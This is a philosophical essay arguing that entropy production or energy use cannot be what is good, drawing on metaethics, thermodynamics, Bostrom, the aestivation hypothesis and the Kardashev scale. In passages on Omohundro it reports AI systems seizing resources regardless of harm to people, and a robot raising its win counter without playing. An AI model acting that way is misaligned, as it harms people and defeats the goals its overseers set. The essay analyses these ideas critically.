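The test has a weakness, because a correct definition may not be obvious. A child who can pick out circles may still wonder whether every point on a circle is the same distance from the centre. In a preface he never finished, Moore himself had second thoughts about how he had first presented the argument, according to a later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*. But this weakness does little to help the woman. Once the child has seen a compass at work, she will probably agree that equal distance was what made the shapes circles all along, whereas hardly anyone who learns to calculate a change in entropy by dividing heat by temperature concludes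 that this is what they always meant by "good".

### Water and H₂O

Moore's test can show that "good" and "entropy-raising" differ in meaning, but it can't show that they refer to different things. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, accept that being water and being composed of H₂O molecules are one property, although the two phrases never had the same meaning. A chemist in 1780 who knew what "water" meant could still wonder whether it was an element or a compound.

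Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, uses this to defend the view that goodness is a natural property. He relies on a causal theory of how words refer. People first identified gold by its colour and weight, and sometimes mistook other yellow minerals for it. They learned to test it, taught one another the tests and deferred to experts, so over the centuries their beliefs about "gold" came closer to being true of the element with 79 protons. According to the causal theory, this is why the word refers to that element, even when spoken by someone who had never heard of a proton. Boyd thinks that "good" refers in the same way to whatever natural property has guided its use. For him, this property is a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship and cooperation, each of which makes the others easier to get. Adams (2003), in *Anticonsequentialism and Transcendence*, notes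 that Boyd considers the causal roles too complex to yield a definition.

By this theory, the woman would have to show that entropy has guided what people call good. A nurse who sits up with a patient for eight hours gives off about 100 watts of heat, which adds roughly 10,000 J/K of entropy to a room at 300 K. An arsonist who burns ten tonnes of library books adds about 500 million J/K. If entropy guided the use of "good", people would have some tendency to think the arson about 50,000 times better than the nursing.

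Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, proposes a different natural property. On his view, what is good for a person is roughly what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant and could imagine it vividly. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk will make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear liquids. This explains how people can be wrong about their own good without appealing to anything outside nature. If the woman's enthusiasm survived full information, burning her chairs might be good for her, but only because of what she would want. What is good for her neighbour could differ, since the neighbour would presumably still want somewhere to sit.

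### Moral Twin Earth

The comparison with water also has an awkward consequence. In the 1970s Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different substance, XYZ. When its inhabitants say "water", they refer to XYZ, so a Twin Earther who says "water is not H₂O" is not contradicting chemists on Earth.

Horgan and Timmons ask whether "good" refers to a property in the way "water" does. They suppose that all humans, after perfect reflection, would agree on a theory that judges acts by their consequences, while Martians would agree on one that puts certain duties first. If "good" works like "water", the human word refers to one property and the Martian word to another. The two sides then couldn't contradict each other, just as two people talking about different countries don't when one says "The national president is a crook" and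 the other says "The national president is not a crook". Horgan and Timmons find this incredible, because they think that humans and Martians who met would translate each other's moral words and argue about who was right. In an earlier version, called Moral Twin Earth, they stipulate that a different natural property guides the other planet's use of "good".

The same thought experiment can be run with entropy. Suppose that on some planet the use of "good" follows entropy so closely that people praise bonfires and fine anyone who insulates a loft. They call a plan to burn down a hospital good, and a visitor from Earth calls it bad. If the causal theory applies to "good", both have spoken truly and they have nothing to argue about, which would surprise the visitor.

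A naturalist can reply that the two populations might be describing one property that the Martians keep getting wrong, as people once got gold wrong. Horgan and Timmons rule this out by stipulating that different properties guide the two uses, but a naturalist may doubt that people with such different guides would share a moral vocabulary. Another reply is that the visitor and her hosts do conflict, even if their words refer to different things, because the hospital can't be both burned and left standing. Philosophers remain divided. Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, describes the thought experiment as a threat to the possibility of this kind of naturalism, while *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* defends naturalism but reports that many philosophers consider the objection fatal.

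*Good on Twin Earth* (2014) finds a simpler difference between "good" and "gold", which is that people let scientists settle what gold is but not what is good. If a chemist tells a man that his ring is brass, he may be upset, but he will accept it. He would not start trying to produce more entropy because a physicist told him that goodness was entropy production.

### Parfit's objection

Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that comparisons with water and heat fail for another reason. Before anyone knew about molecules, people thought of heat as whatever it is that melts solids, boils liquids and makes things feel hot. That idea left open what heat was, and physicists later discovered that it was the motion of molecules. Parfit denied that the idea of what someone ought to do leaves a similar question open. He thought that facts about what people ought to do were too different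 in kind from natural facts to turn out to be natural facts themselves.

One of his examples is a hotel on fire, where a guest can save his life only by jumping into a canal. It is a natural fact that jumping would save the guest. This fact explains why he ought to jump, but it seems to be a further fact that he ought to.

The neighbour already accepts that burning his chairs would raise entropy. If being good is the same thing as raising entropy, the woman tells him nothing new by adding that burning them would be good.

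A naturalist can object that a fact someone already knows may be news when it is put differently. A man may know that Eric Blair is at the door and still be astonished to hear that George Orwell is. But he is astonished because he also learns that his visitor wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The neighbour would similarly have to learn something else about entropy, such as that it is worth caring about, and the woman has yet to show him that. I doubt that Parfit's objection defeats every form of naturalism, since a reader of Boyd could say that facts about human needs are already the sort of thing people care about. The objection is stronger against a theory that identifies goodness with something as remote from human concerns as entropy.

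### Two lifeless worlds

A defender of entropy could give up the claim about words and maintain only that a world with more entropy is better. Moore tested claims about value by imagining a thing existing alone, without its usual causes and effects, and asking what it is worth.

G. E. Moore argued against Henry Sidgwick's view that it would be irrational to produce beauty that no human being could ever contemplate. Moore imagined one world with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and another that was a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, even if nobody would ever see either. Sidgwick would have said that the two were equally worthless, and many readers agree with him. By 1912, when he published *Ethics*, Moore had come to think that nothing could be good in itself unless it involved some consciousness.

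For entropy, the worlds can be much plainer. Each contains two one-tonne blocks of iron and nothing else. In the first world, one block is at 600 K and the other at 300 K, and a perfect barrier keeps them apart for ever. In the second, both are at 450 K. The matter and the total energy are the same (if a kilogram of iron always takes 450 joules to warm by one degree), and no living thing has ever existed or ever will. The second world has about 53,000 J/K more entropy:

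2 × 450,000 × ln 450 − 450,000 × (ln 600 + ln 300) ≈ 53,000 J/K.

It is hard to see why the second should be better. Someone might prefer the first because its temperature difference could run an engine, but there is nobody to build one. Someone else might prefer the second because it seems more peaceful, but then their reason is its peace, or perhaps its beauty. Even a reader who shares Moore's preference for the unseen mountains has no reason to prefer lukewarm iron.

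The woman could insist that she prefers the second world, and no calculation would refute her. But she would then be relying on her own sense of what is valuable, as Moore relied on his, and could no longer use the physics to support her view.

She would also have to choose a description, since Jaynes's two chemists disagree about whether mixing raises the entropy of their argon. If goodness were entropy, mixing would make a lifeless box of argon better under one description and no better under the other. This dependence on description is tolerable in a quantity that engineers use to calculate available work, but it would be strange in goodness.

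### Pleasure as a physical quantity

There is a much better argument for a physical value:

1. Pleasure is good, and more of it is better.
2. Pleasure is a physical state of the brain.
3. Therefore, there is something physical of which more is better.

Many people accept the first premise, and most philosophers who think the mind is physical could accept something like the second. The argument also does fairly well on the test of isolation, because most people would think a world containing only one contented animal was better than a world of iron.

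The conclusion doesn't apply to entropy. A human brain uses about 20 watts whether the person is enjoying dinner or has toothache, so in either case it adds about 0.07 J/K of entropy to a warm room every second. Pleasure must be some more detailed feature of what the brain does with its energy.

Tegmark mentions a related quantity as a candidate, the amount of consciousness, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi identifies with integrated information. In the 1990s, Tononi and his colleagues used a simpler precursor of this measure, the sum of the Shannon entropies of a system's parts minus the entropy of the whole. Two lamps that go on and off at random, independently, have one bit each and two bits together, so the result is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If the lamps always match, they have only one bit together, and the result is 1. The modern measure, Φ, measures how much of a system's power to affect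 its own future would disappear if the system were cut in two at its weakest point.

Tegmark thinks that the universe would have no meaning without consciousness, on most reasonable definitions of "meaning". But he asks whether 10 billion people in unbearable suffering would be better than 9 billion happy ones. If each person adds the same amount of consciousness, the suffering world contains 11 per cent more of it. A machine that maximised consciousness would choose that world, because its goal takes no account of suffering.

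An agent that maximised Φ, the measure of consciousness in Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, might do so without people. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough network of simple logic gates could have more Φ than a human brain while doing nothing anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a network would be conscious. Others took the example as a reason to doubt the theory.

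A physical measure of value would at least have to distinguish pleasure from pain. Michael Johnson attempted such a measure in *Principia Qualia* (2016). He assumed that every experience has a structure that a mathematical object can fully represent, and conjectured that the more symmetrical the object, the more pleasant the experience. An object's symmetries are the changes that leave it looking the same. A square has eight, counting rotations, reflections and leaving it alone, while a triangle with three unequal sides has only the last. Johnson and his collaborators hoped to test the idea by looking for harmony among the brain's rhythms.

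The proposal has the merit that an experiment might show it to be false. But nobody can yet write down the object that represents an experience, so a brain scan can serve only as a proxy. Synchronised brain activity is not enough for pleasure, since much of the brain fires in synchrony during a generalised epileptic seizure, when the patient is usually unconscious. Johnson can reply that an unconscious patient has no experience to be symmetrical, but then he needs a theory of consciousness before he can measure pleasure.

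If he turns out to be right, physicists would have discovered what pleasure is, not what is good. A salt crystal is also highly symmetrical, but nobody would think a warehouse full of salt crystals was an achievement unless the crystals felt something. And if scientists found instead that pleasure belonged to an immaterial soul, a doctor would have just as much reason to give morphine as she has now.

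This distinction holds even if pleasure and the physical quantity are one thing. Whatever is true of one would then be true of the other, so the quantity really would be good, but the explanation of why it is good would still begin with how pleasure feels. People knew that pain was bad before they knew anything about neurons, and they would judge a proposed measure of pain by whether it matched what people in pain reported. They would reject one that gave a high pleasantness score to somebody suffering from a kidney stone. Since the value comes from the feeling, it doesn't extend to other physical quantities.

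It also does not follow from "more pleasure is better" that pleasure is worth maximising. Moore borrows an argument from Plato's *Philebus*, in which Socrates asks whether a life of the greatest pleasure would be enough without memory or knowledge. A person living it could not remember having been pleased or even know that he was pleased now. Socrates calls this the life of an oyster. If such a life lacks something, then pleasure is not the only good, and an agent that maximised it could destroy other goods. A machine might find that it could reach a high total with the fewest resources by creating many beings that feel pleasure but have no memory or knowledge.

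What is good may not correspond to any single physical quantity. Horgan and Timmons, discussing theories of mind, imagine Martians who think and want things much as people do but have silicon in their heads. If such Martians could feel pleasure, no measurement specific to neurons would capture it. A measure that did would have to be more abstract, as Johnson's is.

### Whose reason it would be

Boyd lists a challenge to his own kind of view that also applies to all these proposals. If the desire-based view of reasons is right and goodness is a natural fact, a perfectly rational creature might know all about goodness and still find it irrelevant to deciding what to do.

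Bernard Williams defended a broader version of the desire-based view. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from their existing motivations, which include loyalties and habits of feeling as well as desires. Deliberation can correct mistakes, so a man who wants a gin and tonic, and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin, has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. Williams also discussed Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insist he join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thought that if nothing Owen cares about could lead him to enlist, he has no reason to enlist, though his family could still criticise him in other ways.

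The neighbour is in Owen's position, and the woman plays the part of Owen's family. Nothing the neighbour cares about gives him a reason to burn his chairs, and better information about entropy won't change that. But he almost certainly cares about his own pleasure, and probably about his children's, so he would have a reason to increase it even if it turned out to be a symmetry.

Externalists reply that some reasons don't depend on motivation. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on any Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will feel as bad as it would on any other day. Parfit thought the man plainly has a reason to choose the ache. Williams's followers can answer that the man's hatred of pain gives him a motive to start from, and that he would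 drop his exception for Tuesdays if he deliberated soundly. Parfit stipulated that he would not. People disagree about whether the man still has a reason to choose the ache in that case, though most would want to change his mind.

If the externalists are right, the neighbour may have a reason to raise entropy even though he has no interest in doing so. But something must still make it a reason. Agony can give someone a reason because of how it feels. The two iron worlds suggest that entropy has no comparable feature, so externalism leaves the woman's case open but does little to support it.

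Someone who thinks a physical quantity is what is good might hope for an argument that any intelligent being would accept. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008) denies that such arguments exist. Every mind is a physical system, and accepting an argument is an event in that system, perhaps a transistor switching to +3 volts. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind in which, at that moment, a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor and sets it to −3 volts, so that this mind does not accept the argument. No argument could stop him, because a mind's construction determines how arguments affect it.

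Yudkowsky also argues that there are so many possible minds that a claim about all of them has an enormous number of chances to be false. This argument is weaker, because a claim about infinitely many things can still be true, as it is that no even number is odd. The little grey man is better evidence because the example shows how to build a mind that is an exception. Someone could refuse to call the result a mind, an objection that a companion essay, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, anticipates, but excluding dissenters by definition doesn't persuade them.

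None of this shows that nothing is good, because the same claim applies to science and mathematics. If someone has drawn four red balls and one white one from a barrel, a standard rule puts the chance that the next is red at 5/7. A mind that starts from a different assumption about the barrel can follow the laws of probability just as strictly and arrive at 2/7. Their disagreement doesn't mean that the barrel has no definite contents. Moral truths, if there are any, could likewise be true without convincing everyone.

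The two minds can keep drawing balls from the barrel, though, and the one with the worse assumption will usually lose its bets. The woman can bet on how much heat her chairs will give off and win every time.

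## Energy as a means and energy use as an end

A person who doesn't care about entropy still needs free energy to heat his house and cook his supper, and almost any agent needs it for something. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, including a tendency to acquire resources, unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk on the paper, he names space, time, free energy and matter as the basic resources and says that having more of them helps with almost every goal. He gives the example of a robot that cares only about chess. With more energy it can play more games and examine more moves, and it has no particular concern for anyone it harms in getting that energy.

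Such a robot would also avoid waste. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out that an agent spends resources on an efficiency improvement once and benefits for the rest of its life. If working out a better search method takes a day's electricity and the method then saves 1 per cent, the robot recovers that electricity in a hundred days, so it should look for the method early. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call Omohundro's arguments compelling but mainly philosophical, and offer a mathematical model.

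The woman with the bonfire is an exception. She needs free energy too, but her goal is the burning itself, so a stove that heated the house with half the wood would be worse for her than an ordinary one.

### Starlight that nobody uses

Most of the free energy around us is going to waste, if anyone could have used it. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) describes suns heating empty rooms and a cosmic supply of negentropy turning into entropy. Negentropy is the amount by which a thing's entropy falls short of the maximum it could have with the same energy. Bostrom also regrets the unused energy that goes down black holes, where a machine that maximised entropy would try to put it.

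He estimates the loss in human lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. Advanced technology might get 10⁴² computing operations per second from each of them, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore run

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated human minds at a time. If each lives for a century, a century's delay in settling the supercluster costs 10³⁸ lives, and a second's delay costs about 3 × 10²⁸, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. If people have to be biological, with ten billion of them around each star, a second still costs more than 10¹³ lives.

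Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny share of what is available, while extinction loses all of it. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, or 1 per cent of that time. The calculation counts lives that would otherwise never begin. He accepts that someone who cares only about people who will exist anyway would give more weight to speed, because those people might die before the benefits arrive.

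The loss of starlight may be smaller than it seems. By the figures in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a star radiates only about 0.07 per cent of its mass over its lifetime, so a civilisation that could turn matter directly into energy would still have nearly all of that mass to use. The lost light is a waste only because people could have used it to live good lives, and someone who expected all those lives to be miserable would welcome the loss.

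### The cost of erasing a bit

Simulated minds need energy partly because computers have to erase information. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit gives off heat of at least

E = kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature of the surroundings. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. The second law requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much, and raising it by k ln 2 at temperature T takes kT ln 2 of heat.

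| Temperature of the surroundings | Minimum heat per bit | Bits erased per joule, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K, a warm room | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 3 K, roughly the temperature of space | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ J | 3.5 × 10²² |

The woman's fire gave off 60 million joules. If that energy had been available as useful work, it could have erased 2 × 10²⁸ bits in her garden, or a hundred times as many in deep space.

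She would get that hundredfold gain only if the surroundings themselves were cold. Putting the computer in a refrigerator would not be enough, because even a perfect refrigerator needs work equal to 99 times the heat it moves from 3 K to 300 K. Removing 2.9 × 10⁻²³ J of heat would therefore bring the total back to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J.

A computer can avoid some of this energy use by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. It then erases nothing, and in principle those steps need not give off any heat. But errors still occur, and correcting them requires erasing bits.

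### Waiting for a colder universe

Space cools as it expands, so a joule will erase more bits of information in the future than it does today. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that we see no aliens because they are waiting for the universe to cool. The paper calls this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

The background radiation that fills space is at about 3 K. In roughly 1.4 trillion years, by one estimate, it will have cooled below the faint radiation of the cosmic horizon, which stays at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. One joule would then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does now. The mass of the Earth, converted into energy, would power more computing than the mass of the observable universe would today. Because the temperature has a minimum, the civilisation also has a reason to stop waiting. If space went on cooling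 for ever and waiting had no downside, the civilisation would always do better by waiting longer, and so would never compute anything.

In practice, quantum effects would probably limit the gain. Sandberg and his co-authors think a more realistic civilisation might start computing when the universe has cooled to 10⁻⁸ K, in around 270 billion years, when each joule would allow about 300 million times as much computation as it could today. They use computation as a measure because pursuing happiness, knowledge or almost anything else involves processing information. They do not claim that computing is anyone's final goal.

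Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the aestivation argument confuses energy with free energy. A computer can put its entropy into anything that has room for more, not only into the background radiation, as the argument assumes. One bit of negentropy is then enough to erase one bit at any time, whatever the temperature of space.

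The two one-tonne blocks of iron in the lifeless world, at 600 K and 300 K, would do for this. Suppose an ideal engine between them drives a machine that erases bits and passes their entropy to the cooler block, until both blocks reach 450 K. The blocks then have 53,000 J/K more entropy than before, so the machine can have erased

53,000 / (k ln 2) ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁷ bits.

Well-insulated blocks would erase the same number of bits today or in a trillion years, because the calculation does not include the temperature of space.

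Waiting pays only after a civilisation has used up all such differences within its reach and has nothing left to exploit except the contrast between its own matter and the cooling sky. For matter with heat capacity C at temperature T_R, under a sky at temperature T, Bennett and colleagues give the number of bits it can erase as

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

Suppose the matter and the sky both start at 3 K, and the sky cools to 1.5 K. A civilisation that waits for the full difference gets 2 − 1 − ln 2 = 0.31, in units of C / k ln 2. One that uses up each small difference as it appears, in a hundred steps of equal temperature ratio, gets only 0.0024. Waiting therefore helps at that stage, but Bennett and colleagues say the civilisation could even then shut some of the background radiation in a box and use that as a further reservoir. It would have a reason to take control of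 all reachable matter before it had any reason to sleep.

Both arguments simplify how an expanding universe behaves, so neither establishes what the far future would be like. But the reply removes the main reason for doing nothing now, and it shows that the amount of energy, as distinct from free energy, is a poor guide to what an agent can do.

### The Kardashev scale

Some people nevertheless judge a civilisation by how much energy it uses. Their usual measure comes from a 1964 paper by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev. Ventura (2026), in *The Kardashev Scale Doesn’t Describe Aliens. It Describes Us*, explains that the paper dealt with the radio engineering problem of keeping a message detectable across the distances between stars. The transmitter's power was part of the answer.

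In the version that Prisco (2026), in *Elon Musk’s plans refer to an idea conceived in the 1960s*, describes, a Type I civilisation can use all the energy of its planet, a Type II civilisation all the energy of its star, and a Type III civilisation that of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later supplied a formula for the values in between:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

where P is the power a civilisation uses, in watts. Type I is then 10¹⁶ watts, Type II is 10²⁶ and Type III is 10³⁶. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the logarithm of that is 13.3, so K is 0.73. Ventura notes that we have already passed the level that Kardashev himself called Type I. He had set it at about 4 × 10¹² watts, close to what the world was using when he wrote.

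In Sagan's formula, ten times as much power adds only 0.1 to the score. Humanity would need 500 times its present power to reach Type I and five trillion times to reach Type II. If people generated 10¹⁶ watts on Earth from nuclear fuel, the waste heat would average 20 watts per square metre, about five times the extra heating from doubling carbon dioxide. Monitor.hr's *Kao iz nekog SF romana*, a Croatian news summary, mentions critics who warn that using all the Earth's resources would destroy the planet and who propose moving industry into space.

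Zaza Osmanov, a SETI Institute affiliate, told Prisco that the scale is almost the only scientific framework for objectively assessing a civilisation's technological level. His claim is about what a civilisation can do and leaves open whether it should do it.

Elon Musk has made climbing the Kardashev scale an aim. In February 2026 his rocket company SpaceX took over his AI company xAI, and a memo he signed, reported by Scientific American, set out a plan for up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. Cosmic Log's *Elon Musk lays out a new vision as SpaceX acquires xAI* (2026) quotes him as calling them "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". In a longer extract in SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI*, he adds that even a millionth of the Sun's energy would be over a million times what civilisation now uses.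 If civilisation uses 2 × 10¹³ watts, the multiple is about 19 million.

Musk also gives other purposes. The satellites would run AI for billions of people, and Tesla North's *SpaceX and xAI Officially Merge in Massive Musk Power Play* (2026) quotes a further ambition, to "understand the Universe and extend the light of consciousness to the stars". Energy is a means to those purposes. But *SpaceX的终极赌注* (2026), a column by a Chinese writer who uses the name NASA爱好者 ("NASA fan"), reports that one part of Musk's pay depends on SpaceX running data centres in space that draw at least 100 terawatts (10¹⁴ watts), five times what all of humanity uses now. As reported, the condition does not depend on what the computers do with the electricity.

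### Verdon's case for measuring energy

Verdon, the co-founder of effective accelerationism, defends energy more generally as a measure of civilisation. He argues that it is objective and hard to game, unlike pleasure or gross domestic product (GDP). This argument has some merit. Nobody knows how to compare one person's pleasure with another's, and a drug can produce pleasure while ruining the life of the person who takes it. A government can raise GDP by paying one team to dig holes and another to fill them in. A joule is the same for everybody, and falsifying a meter reading does not supply the energy needed to melt steel.

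On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon described life as "a sort of fire that seeks out free energy in the universe". An actual fire is a good test of his measure. Suppose the woman burns 60 million joules' worth of furniture every day, and everyone on Earth copies her. That adds about 700 watts per person, which raises humanity's power use from 20 trillion watts to nearly 26 trillion. Its Kardashev score rises from 0.73 to 0.74, even though people have lost their furniture.

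Efficiency has the opposite effect. If engineers halved the energy needed for everything people now do, the score would fall to 0.70, although nobody would be worse off and most people would have lower bills. People might well spend the savings on things that use more energy, but this would only return the score to its earlier level, even though they would have gained those things.

Omohundro's chess robot could fail much as the machine with the chilled thermometer did. If its goal were a high number in the register that counts its wins, it could raise that number without playing chess. The bonfires are different because they do give off the heat, but nobody wanted it.

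Verdon could reply that fuel costs money, so people who waste it will lose out to people who don't. That works as long as nobody is rewarded for the amount of energy they use. Suppose SpaceX were running 100 terawatts of data centres and designed chips that did the same computing with a tenth of the electricity. By the condition in the column, the company would have gone from meeting the target to reaching only a tenth of it. Customers would probably refuse to pay for wasteful chips, but then their demand for computing would be what kept the company from wasting energy to meet the target.

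Verdon's formula for a civilisation's intelligence, power multiplied by intelligence per watt, gives credit for efficiency. But it needs a measure of intelligence, which is at least as hard to define as GDP and probably easier to game than a measure of energy use.

Any figure for the world's total energy use also depends on how the energy is counted. Bento, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2026) explain in *New demand goals for energy and climate resilience* that statistics of primary energy (the coal, sunlight and other resources that go into the energy system) count hydroelectricity as the electricity it produces, but count other renewable sources as the fuel that a power station would have burnt to produce the same electricity. If that power station is 40 per cent efficient, a unit of electricity from a wind turbine counts two and a half times as much as one from a dam. Bento and colleagues prefer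 to count final energy (the electricity, heat and fuel that reach users). This came to 420 billion billion joules in 2019, which gives a Kardashev score of 0.71.

Sunlight raises a similar difficulty, since it turns into heat whether or not anyone uses it, as it did on the plot of soil with and without a tree. A solar panel raises humanity's score, even though the roof tiles beside it may give off just as much heat without raising it. The panel matters to the people in the house because it runs the fridge.

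### Energy use and well-being

People without electricity cannot run a fridge and would benefit from more energy. Rob Jackson and colleagues tried to find out where the benefits level off. In *Human well-being and per capita energy use* (2022), they compared energy use per person with nine measures of health, prosperity and environmental quality in 140 countries from 1971 to 2018. They looked at the best performance that countries achieved at each level of energy use, since a country may do badly for reasons unrelated to energy.

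Eight of the nine measures, including life expectancy, infant mortality and happiness, improved steeply and then levelled off at between 10 and 75 gigajoules (GJ) per person per year. Five levelled off by 30 GJ. A gigajoule is a billion joules, and 75 GJ a year is a steady 2,400 watts. The ninth measure, air quality, kept improving up to 125 GJ, perhaps because countries tend to clean up their air only after becoming rich. According to Stanford University's *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health* (2022), the average American uses 284 GJ a year.

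The world average was 79 GJ. Jackson and colleagues calculated that, if everyone had an equal share and nothing else held them back, this would be enough for at least 95 per cent of the best performance on every measure. Humanity's score of 0.73 is also based on an average of about 79 GJ. On these figures, everyone could live roughly as well as people do anywhere without the score rising. If everyone used as much as the average American, the score would be 0.79.

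Some of the levelling off was bound to happen, because once everybody in a country has electricity, the share who have it cannot rise, however much they use. The comparison also can't show that a rich country would lose nothing by cutting back, because its houses, roads and jobs may depend on high energy use in ways that another country's don't. National energy figures also leave out the energy used abroad to make a country's imports, so a country that imports its steel and cars can seem to use less energy than it does.

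Later work supports the idea of a threshold, but the level of that threshold is much less certain. Bento and colleagues put the minimum for a decent standard of living at 13 to 18 GJ of final energy per person, and cite estimates of a sufficient amount that range from 60 to 221 GJ. They stress that national averages hide large differences, and about half the people in their sample use less than 21 GJ. Bringing everyone up to the decent minimum would take about 17 per cent more final energy than the world uses now, so using more energy would be an improvement for the poorest people.

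At the other extreme, Bento and colleagues estimate from published carbon footprints that 20 very rich people used an average of 121,000 GJ each in 2018, including 77,000 GJ on their yachts. If everyone used energy this way, humanity would have a Kardashev score of about 1.05, which is past Type I, and most of the energy would go to yachts.

What a country uses its energy for also matters. The study summarised in P2P Foundation's *Satisfying Human Needs at Low Energy Use* links good public services with better satisfaction of human needs and lower energy requirements, and economic growth with the reverse. These are correlations, and countries with good public services may have other advantages. The findings still make it hard to infer a country's well-being from its energy use.

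A defender of the energy measure could fairly object to treating 75 GJ as a permanent ceiling, because benefits level off only until somebody invents a new use for energy. A survey of household firewood needs in 1750 might have shown that nobody gained much after the first few tonnes, but it would not have accounted for hospital scanners or air travel. However, a scanner is valuable because it finds tumours, and one that found them with half the electricity would be better.

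### Growth without end

If more energy use were always better, it would have to keep growing. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, fears that a civilisation that stopped increasing its energy use would stagnate. In response, the astrophysicist Adam Becker calculates that at the present rate of growth, humanity would be using all the energy of all the stars in the observable universe 3,700 years from now (*More Everything Forever*, 2025, quoted in Tushnet's review *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*).

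If those stars together give off about 10⁴⁹ watts, the calculation implies growth of a little over 2 per cent a year. At that rate, humanity would be using the Sun's whole output in about 1,400 years. It would never reach all the stars, because nothing travels faster than light. In 3,700 years, people setting out from Earth could reach only stars within 3,700 light years, a small part of our own galaxy.

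Later growth would still have to slow down. The volume that a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of the time, so if stars are evenly spread, doubling the time gives it at most eight times as many. Growth of 2 per cent a year multiplies energy use by more than seven every century. Exponential growth like this must eventually exceed cubic growth, even without the limits of the reachable universe.

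Anyone who regards a civilisation as a failure when its energy use stops rising must therefore expect every civilisation to fail. Someone who wants energy for the sake of good lives need not expect this, because lives could stay good or improve at constant power. None of this is a reason to avoid growth in the next century.

### How a means becomes an end

Power was the right thing for Kardashev to measure because a radio telescope can detect a strong transmitter more easily than a weak one, whether or not the people who built it are happy. Other writers then used his types to rank civilisations, and Sagan's formula gave humanity a mark of 0.73, which looks as though it ought to be higher. The figure was an accurate measure of power, but Ventura remarks on how readily people have turned the ability to command more power into a definition of progress.

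John Stuart Mill noticed the same thing about money. He wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that money is worth only what it will buy, yet people often come to want it for itself, sometimes more than anything they could buy with it. This happens partly because money is useful for nearly everything, so people busy earning it seldom have to ask what it is for. Free energy is also useful for nearly everything, so someone who doesn't yet know what she will want next year is unlikely to be worse off for having stored more of it.

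The Kardashev scale, though, measures the energy that a civilisation uses, so stored energy adds nothing to the score. A civilisation that pursued a higher score for its own sake would be more like a man who judged his wealth by how much he spent, and threw money away to raise the figure, than like a miser, who keeps his money.

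## Ethical systems that oppose entropy, welcome it, or prize organised complexity

The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald thought people should conserve free energy where they can and use it well. He based this advice on the second law of thermodynamics, from which effective accelerationists derive a duty to grow. Other writers start from the same law and conclude that people should create order, or that existence is evil. They all accept that entropy rises, so their differences must come from their other assumptions.

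### Ostwald's energetic imperative

Ostwald gave his rule its best-known form in *Der energetische Imperativ* (1912). Clément Vidal quotes it in translation in *The Beginning and the End* (2013): "Waste not free energy; treasure it and make the best use of it." The title plays on Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Ostwald thought his rule was superior because it covers everything a person does, while Kant's covers only how people treat one another. Because dissipation cannot be undone, he compared it to the sin against the Holy Ghost, which can never be forgiven.

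Ostwald also tried to derive fairness from his rule against wasting energy. He argued that unfair treatment provokes resistance, which wastes energy. But this makes fairness depend on whether the victims can resist. A factory owner would break the rule by cheating workers who then go on strike, but seemingly not by cheating workers who are too frightened to complain.

Ostwald measured cultural progress partly by efficiency, the share of raw energy that people turn into a useful form. A petroleum lamp of his time turned about 2 per cent of its fuel's energy into light, and a gas lamp with a glowing mantle about 10 per cent. He thought law and order brought a similar improvement, since people who aren't fighting can use their energy for something else.

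In *"Energetic" Theories of Culture* (1909), the sociologist Max Weber reviewed an earlier book by Ostwald and objected that Ostwald was deducing standards of value from the facts of his own speciality. Weber found the same habit in the historian L. M. Hartmann, who had told people to serve the historical trend towards collective organisation. Weber remarked that, by Hartmann's rule, Rockefeller and J. P. Morgan must be ethically admirable, because socialist theory counts their giant companies as early steps towards socialism.

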